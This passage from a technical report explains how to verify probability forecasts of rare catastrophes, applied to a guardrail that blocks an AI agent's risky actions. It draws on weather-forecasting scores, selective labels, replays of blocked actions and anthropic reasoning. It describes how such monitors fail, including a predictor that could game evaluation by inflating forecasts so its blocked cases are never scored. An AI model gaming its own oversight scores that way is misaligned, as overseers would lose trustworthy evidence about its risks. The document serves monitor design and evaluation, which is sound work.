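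For example, the company releases about 3,300 actions a year in the group with the highest forecasts below the alarm threshold, and their mean forecast is 1 in 9,900. Blocking them too would raise the Peirce score from 0.950 to 0.963. This would prevent one more loss every three years but cause about 10,000 more false alarms in that time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a loss and a blocked action cost the company, which the Peirce score doesn't take into account.

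Ebert and Milne accept that the Peirce score encourages more overforecasting than the Heidke score and regard this as a merit. They say that how much overforecasting is acceptable depends on the event and on how people react to alarms. The share of alarms that are true is useful for a guardrail that acts on probabilities, although Ebert and Milne dismiss it entirely, even for breaking ties between equally skilful forecasts. An engineer who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true. The share also tests calibration, since it should match the mean forecast for blocked actions.

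The Peirce score is more useful for comparing two predictors that block about the same number of actions, because the one with the higher score catches more of the dangerous actions.

### Why scores fade as events get rarer

Most scores also become uninformative as events get rarer. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) showed this in *The extreme dependency score* with 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They counted an event whenever the rain gauge reading exceeded a threshold, and recalculated the scores each time they raised the threshold.

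At each step they first removed any bias, meaning a difference between the number of alarms and the number of events. If 10% of the observed totals were above the threshold, they counted the highest 10% of the forecasts as alarms. They compared the weather model with random forecasts and with persistence, a simple method that predicts the next six hours will be like the last six.

Hits became scarce faster than events did. Suppose the event has a base rate p and the forecaster issues alarms equally often but at random. The alarm and the event then coincide in a share p² of all cases, so the hit rate is p and falls to zero along with the base rate. Real forecasts do better, but their hit rate still typically falls, roughly in proportion to a power of p:

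H ≈ κ × p^δ

Here κ is a constant, and a smaller δ means that the forecasts keep more of their skill as events get rarer. The estimates for Eskdalemuir were:

| Forecasts | δ | Fall in the hit rate when events become ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Weather model | 0.21 | By a factor of 1.6 |
| Persistence | 0.48 | By a factor of 3 |
| Random | 1 | By a factor of 10 |

The weather model was clearly the best of the three, but the standard scores made this hard to see at high thresholds. Accuracy approached 1 for all three because nearly every case became a correct negative. The Peirce score approached 0 for all three because H and F both approached 0, and the Heidke score, which equals the Peirce score when there is no bias, also approached 0. The odds ratio (hits × correct negatives ÷ false alarms ÷ misses) grew for the weather model, so whether its skill appeared to rise or fall depended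 on the score used.

The limits hold only if the number of alarms stays roughly in proportion to the number of events. The guardrail raises 95 alarms for every loss, so its Peirce score of 0.95 for an event that follows only 21 proposed actions in a million does not contradict them. If every blocked action had a forecast of exactly 1% and the company could block only 21 actions a year, one for each expected loss, it would prevent about 0.2 losses a year and the Peirce score would drop to 0.01.

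### From the extreme dependency score to EDI and SEDI

Since the hit rate itself vanishes, Stephenson and colleagues proposed measuring how slowly it does so. Their extreme dependency score is

EDS = 2 ln p ÷ ln(pH) − 1

where pH is the share of all cases that are hits. As events get rarer, the score approaches (1 − δ) ÷ (1 + δ), which is 0 for random forecasts and 1 for forecasts whose hit rate never fades. At Eskdalemuir it settled at about 0.65 for the weather model and 0.35 for persistence, and it was already nearly constant at thresholds below 5 millimetres of rain.

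*Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) describes two serious faults in the score. One is that it ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicts the event has a hit rate of 1 and gets a perfect score. A guardrail that blocked every action would also score 1.

The EDS also depends on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson give an invented example in which a system keeps a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5% across two periods. The EDS is 0.59 in the first period, when the event happens 10% of the time, and 0.34 in the second, when it happens 30% of the time. A company that used the EDS could therefore conclude that its predictor had deteriorated when its agent had only begun to propose dangerous actions more often.

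Once the forecasts are free of bias, the false-alarm rate for a rare event is close to the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson therefore replaced p with F, which gives the extremal dependence index:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) ÷ (ln F + ln H)

They also proposed a symmetric version, whose value stays the same if someone swaps the labels "event" and "non-event":

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] ÷ [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]

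The EDI and SEDI both range from −1 to 1, with 0 for random forecasts. In the example with two periods, the EDI is 0.67 and the SEDI is 0.71 in both periods. Always predicting the event no longer earns a perfect score.

For Finley, ln F is −3.64, ln H is −0.60, ln(1 − F) is −0.03 and ln(1 − H) is −0.80. Then

EDI = (−3.64 + 0.60) ÷ (−3.64 − 0.60) ≈ 0.72

SEDI = (−3.64 + 0.60 + 0.03 − 0.80) ÷ (−3.64 − 0.60 − 0.03 − 0.80) ≈ 0.75

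These values illustrate the arithmetic, but they don't fairly measure Finley's skill because he issued 100 alarms for 51 tornadoes. Ferro and Stephenson recommend removing this bias before calculating the indices. That would mean keeping only his 51 most confident alarms, but he did not record how confident he was in each.

Skipping this step can greatly change the result. The guardrail's raw table gives an EDI of 0.98. With 21 alarms instead of 2,000, and again assuming that every blocked action had a forecast of 1%, the EDI is 0.40. Most of the apparent skill in the raw figure comes from blocking so many actions.

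### A good index with wrong probabilities

Removing bias also removes the evidence about calibration. To calculate the EDI, a verifier ranks the cases by forecast and counts the highest ones as alarms until there are as many alarms as events, so only the order of the forecasts matters. Anna and Ben, the two flood forecasters, both rank every stormy day above every calm day, so they have the same EDI, even though Ben's forecasts for calm days are too low by a factor of 100. If a company divided all its predictor's forecasts by 100, the EDI would not change, but a guardrail with a fixed threshold would allow many of the actions it used to block.

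The same is true of a popular alternative, the area under the ROC curve. The verifier draws this curve by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the guardrail to another point on the curve, so the area measures how well the predictor separates harmful actions from harmless ones. The verifier cannot tell from the area whether outcomes forecast at 0.1% happen about 0.1% of the time.

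A company that reports an EDI should therefore also report the bias, as Ferro and Stephenson suggest, and test the probabilities separately. Even together, the index and the bias are incomplete, because for very rare events the EDI reflects how fast the hit rate falls as events become rarer (δ), but not the level it falls from (κ). Two predictors with nearly the same index can therefore catch different shares of the dangerous actions.

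The EDI and SEDI are also unreliable when counts are small. The EDI is 1 whenever a table has no misses but some false alarms, and the SEDI is undefined if any of the four counts is zero. Even if the guardrail's forecasts were right, it would have no misses in about 37% of years, and its raw EDI in those years would be perfect by luck.

### Overforecasting and ignored alarms

Forecasters of severe events often deliberately raise more alarms than there are events because they expect more blame for a miss than for a false alarm. Murphy (1991) argues in *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events* that this practice results from forcing forecasters to say yes or no. A forecaster who gives a probability can state an honest judgement and let the user decide how cautious to be.

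A consequence predictor gives probabilities, so developers who want more caution can lower the guardrail's threshold instead of inflating the forecasts. Multiplying every forecast by ten would block the same actions as cutting the threshold from 0.1% to 0.01%, but it would also distort the calibration record and use up a yearly risk budget ten times too fast.

Murphy's 1991 paper also suggests telling users how the forecast odds compare with the usual odds, since the probability of a rare event is seldom high. An engineer might dismiss an alarm that gives a 1% chance of losing customer data, so the alarm could add that the odds are about 480 times those for an average action.

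Even well-judged caution produces false alarms, and these may lead people to stop responding to alarms at all. The evidence from tornado warnings is mixed. About three in four American tornado warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found more deaths and injuries in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people who had recently received warnings and found that those in counties with higher ratios were less likely to take shelter or other precautions. Yet about 65% of the respondents thought false alarms were rare or unknown in their area, and their impressions did not predict what they did, so if false alarms made them complacent, it was not because they noticed how frequent false alarms were.

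A larger study did not find the effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. Neither study settles the question, because both relied on what people said they had done, and counties differ in many ways besides their warnings.

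Reducing false alarms can mean missing more real events. Lim and colleagues report that American forecasters have put more emphasis on avoiding false tornado warnings since 2012, and that both the false-alarm ratio and the share of tornadoes that received a warning have fallen.

Unlike a tornado siren, a guardrail blocks the action whether or not anyone pays attention. The danger comes later, if an engineer can review the alarm and release the action. In the running example, engineers would review five or six alarms a day and see a truly dangerous action about once every 18 days. If they approved one in ten of the dangerous actions out of habit, the company would suffer two losses a year on top of the one it expects from actions that never raised an alarm. Its losses would triple even though the predictor's forecasts hadn't changed. The company can check for this by adding invented dangerous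 actions to the queue, set up so they can't run, and counting how many the engineers approve.

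## How the choice of counted cases distorts the result

A verifier can apply a proper score to an accurate record and still rank forecasters wrongly if a case's outcome determines whether it is counted. This happens easily with catastrophes, because people check the forecast after a disaster but rarely after an uneventful day.

### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

In October 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) cite the trial as an example of how people often examine forecasts only after something extreme has happened. People then admire whoever predicted it, as they did with a few economists after the financial crisis of 2007–08. A forecaster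 judged this way does well by always predicting disaster, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with a third of the variance, and a random part with the rest. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and stated it. Another forecaster always gave the long-run average, zero. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it. Their mean squared errors were:

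| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's, but among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error is smaller. Outcomes in that group average about 2.1. The predictable part accounts for only a third of this, about 0.7, and chance accounts for the rest. The perfect forecaster predicts only the predictable part, so its forecasts for this group are too low by about 1.4 on average, while the extremist's are too high by only 1.1.

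The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When most of the variation in outcomes is predictable, the perfect forecaster also scores best when only extreme cases are counted. Catastrophes are mostly unpredictable, since even an excellent forecast rarely gives a catastrophe a high probability.

Lerch and colleagues found the same distortion in real forecasts of American inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they counted only the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four of their models seemed worse at forecasting the current quarter than at forecasting a year ahead.

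The distortion is complete for yes-or-no forecasts. If the company in the running example examines only the actions that caused a loss, a predictor that gives every action a 100% chance of catastrophe gets a perfect score.

An accurate predictor can also look incompetent in an incident report. Over ten years, the company's agent takes 9.7 million actions with a mean forecast of 1 in 2.9 million. If the forecasts are right, about three of these actions will cause losses, out of about ten losses from all released actions. An investigator who reads one of these forecasts in the log after a loss will probably conclude, wrongly, that the predictor failed.

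*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains the remedy with supermarket sales forecasts. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast that was too high, because nobody can forecast negative sales. Grouping items by how many were sold therefore makes even perfect forecasts look biased. Grouping them by forecast avoids this, because items with a forecast of five sales should sell five on average. A reliability diagram groups cases by forecast for the same reason.

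### Test sets built from past incidents

Meteorologists have begun to build test sets from past disasters. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) lets users study how a model did on one type of event, one region or a single event. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) contains 820 periods of extreme heat, extreme cold, extreme rain or tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. These test sets help users find out where a model goes wrong and why.

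A company could collect 200 incident reports in which an AI agent destroyed data, reconstruct what was known before each action, and run its predictor on that information. If the guardrail would have blocked 150 of the actions, its hit rate on these incidents is 75%. But the company can't estimate the false-alarm rate or the calibration from this set, because every action in it caused harm.

Adding harmless actions solves this only if the company knows how it sampled them. Suppose that before it switched on the guardrail, 1,000 actions had forecasts near 1%, and 10 of them caused losses, so the forecasts were right. The company puts all 10 harmful actions into a test set, along with a random tenth of the 990 harmless ones. In the test set, 10 actions out of 109 are harmful, or 9%, and the forecasts look nine times too low. The correction is to count each harmless action ten times, which brings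 the share back to 10 in 1,000. In general,

true odds of harm = odds in the test set × (share of harmless actions sampled ÷ share of harmful actions sampled)

For public incident reports, nobody knows either share. Many losses probably go unreported, and no one counts the similar actions that went well. The hit rate also applies only to the kind of incident that gets reported. If companies mostly report spectacular failures, and those are easier to predict, the estimated hit rate will be too high.

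A company's own incidents make an even worse test set, because every loss on record followed an action that the guardrail released, which means the forecast was below 0.1% every time. The current predictor would therefore have a hit rate of zero on those losses, even if its true hit rate is 95%. A rival that blocked a tenth of all actions at random would catch about 10% of the losses and seem better. *ExtremePhysBench* avoids this problem because its designers chose the cases independently of the forecasts they evaluated. The company can do the same by testing on incidents from firms that didn't use its predictor.

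### Scores that emphasise severe outcomes

It is reasonable to care more about severe outcomes than mild ones, and there is a way to do so without discarding cases. If a predictor forecasts the whole range of possible severities, the verifier can keep every case but score only the part of each forecast that concerns severe outcomes. The most widely used threshold-weighted score is

∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz, from z = t to infinity

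Here y is the severity that occurred, F(z) is the forecast probability of a severity of z or less, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every threshold above t, the lowest severity of interest. It is a proper score, and it penalizes a forecaster who gives severe outcomes too much probability on an ordinary day.

A simple version uses three thresholds. Suppose two predictors forecast how many customers will lose their data:

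| Event | Careful predictor | Alarmist predictor |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 customers | 1% | 50% |
| More than 1,000 customers | 0.1% | 50% |
| More than 10,000 customers | 0.01% | 50% |

Of 100 cases, one is a loss, which affects 2,000 customers. On that case alone, the three Brier scores add up to 1.98 for the careful predictor and 0.75 for the alarmist, so the alarmist looks better. Over all 100 cases, the totals are 1.99 for the careful predictor and 75 for the alarmist.

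In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a threshold-weighted score for the top 5% put the forecasters back in the correct order. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the long-run average 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the leading European physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do better when they counted only the places and times where a record was broken, but the AI models generally did better on weighted scores over all cases. The physics-based model had forecast records more often, and most of its errors were false alarms, which don't count when only actual records are scored. The AI models forecast too few records, so most of their errors were misses. The differences in score came mainly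 from calibration rather than from how well each model distinguished cases where a record was likely.

Even a proper weighted score can penalize false alarms and misses unequally. One of the scores in that comparison, a threshold-weighted squared error, penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a comparable miss. With a threshold of 40°C, a forecast of 41° receives a 3-point penalty if the temperature is 39°, while a forecast of 39° receives a 1-point penalty if the temperature is 41°. A company that wants its guardrail to err towards caution should check a score for this imbalance before choosing it.

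Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, corrected each model's forecasts against the outcomes before scoring them. Two of the three AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. This is a fair way to compare how much information the models contain. But a guardrail acts on the predictor's uncorrected forecasts, so the company has to score those.

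Weighted scores do not make up for a lack of events. Lerch and colleagues found that they were often no better than ordinary scores at telling two forecasters apart. In one experiment on unusually low outcomes, the ordinary logarithmic score was much better at this when the threshold was very low. If no outcome passes the threshold, the forecaster who gave severe outcomes less probability gets the better threshold-weighted score. This is why Ben scored better than Anna over a run of calm days. For a single yes-or-no catastrophe there is only one threshold, so the sum over thresholds is just the Brier score. A company with one defined event is better off using the logarithmic score over all cases and keeping threshold weighting for forecasts of severity.

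### The outcomes that a guardrail hides

The company never learns what its 2,000 blocked actions would have done. If the forecasts are right, these include about 20 of the year's 21 harmful actions, so the company cannot test the forecasts that matter most.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is a recorded outcome. Their usual example is bail. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have missed the trial or committed another crime (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, lending, financial auditing and social media moderation.

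The choice of counted cases misleads predictors that learn from the record as well as the people who test them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on released defendants estimates the risk among people a judge thought safe to release, which differs from the risk among all defendants. Suppose the guardrail allows a backup to be deleted only when a second copy exists. Deleting backups will then look harmless in the record, and a new predictor trained on that record may learn that deleting any backup is harmless.

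The company also cannot count the blocked actions as harmless. If the forecasts are accurate, about 20 of those actions would have caused losses if released. Recording no losses would then have a probability of about 2 in a billion, so the company would reject an accurate predictor. If the company instead leaves blocked actions out and chooses a predictor by its score on released actions, a predictor can score better by forecasting at least 0.1% for any doubtful action, because the guardrail then blocks the action and the forecast is never scored.

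### Bounds on the missing outcomes

The company can at least calculate the range of possible hit rates. Without any assumptions, the 2,000 blocked actions might have caused anywhere from 0 to 2,000 losses. The released actions caused one observed loss, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 0% to 99.95%.

The lower limit on the hit rate rises slightly under the mild assumption that the true risk never falls as the forecast rises. Suppose several years of outcomes have confirmed a risk of about 1 in 9,900 for the released actions with the highest forecasts. The blocked actions must then be at least that risky, so they would have caused at least 0.2 losses a year. This puts the lower limit at 17%, still far below the 95% that the forecasts imply.

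*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which a statistician can replace such bounds with an estimate. The decision must not have depended on relevant information missing from the record, and every kind of case must have had some chance of release. Judges often violate the first condition because they see things in court that nobody writes down. A guardrail that engineers can't overrule satisfies it, because its decision depends only on the saved forecast. But it violates the second, because it blocks every action with a forecast of 0.1% or more.

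*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research that partly solves this problem by using the differences between judges. If courts assign cases almost at random, lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, and the outcomes of those cases can be used to estimate the missing ones. The company could create a similar difference by giving half its machines, chosen at random, a threshold of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. It would then learn what follows actions with forecasts between 0.1% and 0.2%, but not what follows actions with forecasts of 1% or 10%.

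Other researchers fill in the missing outcome when experts consistently make the same decision about a case. If several engineers agree that a blocked command would have erased the only copy of a database, for example, the company could reasonably count that as a loss. This works for actions that are almost certainly harmful, but engineers can't tell from reading a command whether its risk is 1% or 0.1%.

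### Replaying and randomly releasing blocked actions

A software company, unlike a court, can restore a saved copy of its systems, isolate it, carry out the blocked action there and watch what happens for 24 hours. The developers of the software world models described earlier collected their training data in much the same way. The guardrail blocks only five or six actions a day, so the company might be able to replay them all.

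A year of replays would be much more likely to reveal a twofold error in the forecasts than a year of released actions. If the forecasts are accurate, the company should expect 20 losses in the replays, and the count should fall between 12 and 29 about 96% of the time. If the true risk were twice the forecast, the company would have about a 96% chance of seeing 30 or more. With the released actions, where it expects only one loss a year, its chance of catching such an error in a year was 14%.

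These figures assume that the actions are independent and that the copy behaves like the original. A copy without real customers, outside suppliers or attackers will miss any loss that depends on them. If half of all losses depend on them, the replays will produce about 10 losses when the true number is 20, and accurate forecasts will look twice as high as they should be.

The company can check some of the replays against reality by letting a random selection of blocked actions run. It should do this only where it can undo the damage, for example because it has just made and tested a separate backup that the agent can't reach. In these checks, a loss means damage that would have been permanent without that precaution.

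Suppose 1,200 of the year's 2,000 blocked actions qualify, and the company releases a quarter of them at random. If the average forecast for these is also 1%, it should see about three losses among the 300 released actions. Each released action counts as four, because it also represents three similar actions that remained blocked. This weighting is valid because the actions were selected at random, not by the agent or an engineer. But the sample is so small that even zero losses would be only weak evidence against the forecasts, since by the rule of three the risk could still be as high as 1%.

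Random release provides no evidence about actions whose damage nobody can undo, such as a command to a supplier's system that the company can neither copy nor restore. Good calibration on reversible deletions is weak evidence of good calibration on those commands, so the company has to rely on imperfect replays or report the wide bounds.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can affect an outcome through a warning as well as by blocking an action. Suppose the guardrail releases an action but warns an engineer of a 5% risk of data loss. The engineer makes an extra backup, and no loss follows. If this happens every time, the 5% forecasts will look far too high, even though they were right about what would have happened without the backups. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats such effects separately from selective labels, where the outcome is missing. Here the company records a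 real outcome, but its own response has changed it.

In their paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues deal with this by treating a released prediction as an intervention, meaning an action that changes the world. The Predictor has to answer questions of the form

P(loss | situation, do(released forecast = 5%))

The "do" notation comes from the study of causes. Ordinarily, learning that a reliable forecaster had announced 5% would suggest that the situation was already dangerous. Under "do", someone sets the announcement to 5% regardless of the situation, so the announcement may change the Predictor's forecast of what happens next but not its estimates about the past. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the Predictor this distinction partly through toy problems in which announcing a prediction affects the result.

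They also require that a forecast still be the Predictor's answer after its release, which can be impossible. Suppose the engineer makes a backup whenever the forecast is 1% or more, and that the risk of loss is 5% without the backup and 0.01% with it. Any forecast of 1% or more then lowers the risk to 0.01%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 5%, so no forecast is still correct after its release.

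The opposite can happen with a bank. If a published forecast of failure above 50% would make depositors withdraw their money, a forecast of either 5% or 90% might prove accurate once published.

When several forecasts are consistent, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to code with explicit rules that people can audit. If no forecast is consistent, that code can release the one closest to the risk that would result from it. In the backup example, if closeness means the plain difference between the two, the code would release 1%, the lowest forecast that still leads to a backup. The real risk is then 0.01%, so the predictor will appear from the company's records to overstate such risks a hundredfold. Lowering the forecasts to match those records would stop the backups and return the risk to 5%.

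The company therefore has to say which response each forecast assumes. It could ask for the probability of loss if the agent takes the action and nobody adds a precaution, and record who saw each forecast and what they did about it. To test that forecast, it could hide the warning from engineers in a random selection of reversible cases. Looking only at cases where engineers did nothing wouldn't be a fair test, since they probably saw less danger in those.

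Verification can create a problem for the Scientist AI if developers use the results to choose between versions, for example by always keeping the one with the best live score. Bengio and colleagues forbid this because training must not reward the Predictor for what happens after release. Developers may add observed outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

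### When a catastrophe removes its witnesses

Some catastrophes leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore underestimate such risks when they rely on the historical record. The anthropic shadow is their name for the part of history that no observers would have survived to record.

Their simplest model has a catastrophe with probability P, which observers survive with probability Q. Given that observers exist now, the probability that the catastrophe happened in their past is

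PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose 100 planets each have a 50% chance of a catastrophe (P), and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q). Fifty planets escape the catastrophe, and five of the fifty that suffer it still have observers. Only 5 of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9%, therefore have the catastrophe in their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they say that the absence of a past catastrophe gives no grounds for confidence if the event would certainly kill everyone.

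Ćirković and colleagues apply this bias to an argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees for the safety of particle colliders. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years at higher energies than colliders can reach, without setting off a disaster that destroyed either. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if such a disaster had happened, nobody would be here to discuss it. They consider the bias smaller for hazards that scientists can study elsewhere, such as exploding stars, which astronomers also observe in other galaxies.

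Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this overlooks survival itself, which is evidence that potentially fatal catastrophes are rare. Survivors will tend to find few catastrophes in their past, but he shows that the two effects cancel. With a long enough record, survivors should believe that the true rate is close to the rate they observe.

To see how the cancellation works, suppose people look back over 11 equal periods and find one huge volcanic eruption, which they had a 10% chance of surviving. They want to know whether the probability of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

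| Evidence | Which probability it favours |
|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was exactly one eruption | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The last figure is the same as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses, because the 10% chance of surviving an eruption is the same under both hypotheses and drops out. Someone who looks only at the middle row will think that the record hides a much higher risk. Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, which means updating on new evidence while forgetting how probable the hypothesis already was. The factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors will see if the true probability is 50%, but they should not raise their estimate by that factor.

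Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She estimates the rate of eruptions from the Earth's history in the ordinary way. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. The only difference is that Jack could not have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas argues that this doesn't matter, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on the evidence they might have had.

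The reply assumes, as Thomas does, that people who know who and where they are should normally match their beliefs to the known chances, so that a fair coin gets 50%. Some philosophers dispute this. Their theories start from a person who doesn't yet know which of the world's inhabitants they are. On these theories, finding out can count as evidence for a world with fewer people, which leads to the "doomsday argument" that humanity will probably end sooner than it seems. Beliefs about a coin toss could then depend on whether the result affects how many people will ever live. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chance shouldn't depend on that. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a catastrophe that turns the sky green instead of killing anyone.

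The choice between the two views may not change an estimate much. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the shadow by using the age of the Earth. If disasters that destroy planets and prevent new ones were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters come at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas applies the ordinary calculation, again the rule of three, to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang and gets 4.5 billion.

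If Thomas is right, the company in the running example can use its own history in the usual way. A year without a loss then counts as evidence just as much as it would if a loss could not have put the company out of business.

Combining the records of many companies can understate the risk, because companies that closed after a catastrophe are missing from the sample. Suppose 1,000 companies use similar agents, 10% of them suffer a catastrophic loss of data in a year, and 90% of those close down. At the end of the year, 910 companies remain, and only 10 of them have had a catastrophe. A researcher who surveys the survivors will find a rate of 1.1%, about a ninth of the true rate. Thomas accepts that this kind of bias is real, and gives the example of a researcher who seeks out people aged 100 and notes that none of them has died of a heart attack. Their survival is no evidence about their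 diet, because the researcher chose them for having survived.

The remedy is to choose the companies at the start of the year and find out what happened to all of them, including those that closed. Each company should also send its forecasts and logs to an outside body as it produces them, so that the records remain available if it closes.

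## Testing forecasts of severity and extrapolating from lesser harms

When harms vary in size, people see small ones far more often than large ones and can use them as evidence about the large ones. The company in the running example expects about one permanent loss of customer data a year. Suppose its agent also causes 10,000 lesser incidents a year, such as deleted files that an engineer restores. The company records how many days of work each repair takes, and about 100 repairs take more than a day. If the predictor forecasts the whole range of repair times, the company can use those 100 incidents to test the upper part of the range, and perhaps to estimate how often much worse incidents will happen.

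### Occurrence and severity

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether outcomes pass a high threshold t as often as the forecasts imply, and whether the outcomes that pass it, called exceedances, go as far beyond t as the forecasts imply.

The check on frequency is the comparison of total forecast with total count from earlier, made at a chosen severity:

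occurrence ratio = number of exceedances ÷ sum of the forecast probabilities of an exceedance

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts were too low. To check severity, the verifier takes the part of each forecast that lies above the threshold and finds where the actual outcome y fell within it:

z = [F(y) − F(t)] ÷ [1 − F(t)]

F(y) is the forecast probability of a severity of y or less. If z is 0.9, the forecast was that 90% of exceedances in this situation would be smaller than the one that happened. When the severity forecasts are right, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many lie near 1, the forecast tails are too light, meaning they give too little probability to the largest outcomes.

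Using z avoids a problem with comparing the true and forecast chances of passing the threshold by at least one more day. If both distributions have heavy tails, an incident that has already passed an enormous threshold is almost certain to pass it by another day under either of them, so the two probabilities agree even if the tails are very different.

The combined condition joins the two checks. For each u between 0 and 1,

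R(u) = number of exceedances with z ≤ u ÷ sum of the forecast probabilities of an exceedance

and R(u) should equal u. A forecaster is tail calibrated if this holds in the limit as the threshold rises towards the largest possible outcome.

Suppose the company's forecasts add up to 100 repairs of more than a day, but 150 happen, and only 50 have a z of 0.5 or less when 75 should. R(0.5) is then 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5, as it should be, even though the forecasts understate both how often long repairs happen and how long they last. R(1) reveals the error because it is 1.5 instead of 1. The company should therefore plot R(u) for every u and also check the frequency and length of long repairs separately.

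### Forecasts that pass only one check

Suppose a predictor understates the chance of every repair longer than a day by a factor of 100, but gets the proportions among them right. If it forecasts that a tenth of these repairs will last more than three days, a tenth of them do. The values of z are then perfectly evenly spread, while the occurrence ratio is 100. Allen and colleagues use a forecast of this kind to show that the severity check is not enough by itself, because a forecast can pass it while understating the chances by any constant factor, however large.

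The opposite failure is less obvious. Suppose half the incidents happen on production machines, where repairs take one day on average, and half on test machines, where they take a tenth of a day. The predictor knows these averages but guesses at random which kind of machine is involved. If repair times are exponentially distributed, about 5% of production repairs last more than three days and practically no test repairs do. Half the forecasts put the chance of such a repair at about 5% and half put it near zero, so the predicted total is right and the occurrence ratio is 1.

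But every repair that takes more than three days is on a production machine, and for half of them the predictor assumed a test machine. For that half, it put the probability of a further day of work at about 1 in 22,000, when the true figure was 37%. Only 28% of the exceedances have a z of 0.5 or less.

The "misinformed forecaster" of Allen and colleagues is a more extreme version. The average repair time, so to speak, varies continuously from case to case, and the forecaster uses an independent draw from the same range of averages. The occurrence ratio is exactly 1 at every threshold. Yet as the threshold rises, the share of exceedances with z below any fixed value under 1 falls to zero, so nearly every extreme outcome is at the very top of what the forecaster thought possible. (If a forecaster gives the same distribution every time, an occurrence ratio that tends to 1 is enough, because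 getting the frequency right at all high thresholds also fixes the severities.)

As with ordinary calibration, a forecast can pass both checks without being informative. For example, a forecaster who gives the long-run distribution of repair times for every action is tail calibrated. Allen and colleagues also construct an "optimistic" forecaster whose tails are right on average but too light given what the forecaster knows. They address this by grouping the cases by information available beforehand, such as the type of action, and repeating the checks in each group. With 100 exceedances a year, the company would have enough data for only a few groups.

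### Rain in Europe

Allen and colleagues applied their checks to 81,548 day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The forecasts came from 51 simulations by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A simple count over these simulations gives zero probability to any rainfall above the wettest of them, so Allen and colleagues compared the raw forecasts with three smoother versions. Two of these used statistical corrections learned from 20 years of past forecasts.

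| Forecast | Calibration over all outcomes | Calibration in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw simulations | Too narrow and too wet | Poor, and worse at higher thresholds |
| Smoothed with a logistic distribution | Apparently worse than the raw forecasts | Better than the raw forecasts, but still poor |
| Corrected, logistic distribution | Much better | Tails too light |
| Corrected, generalised extreme value distribution | Much better | Good |

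The logistic version scored about 1% better on average than the other corrected version, so anyone who chose by score would have picked it despite its unreliable forecasts of heavy rain. Ordinary calibration checks would not have exposed the problem either.

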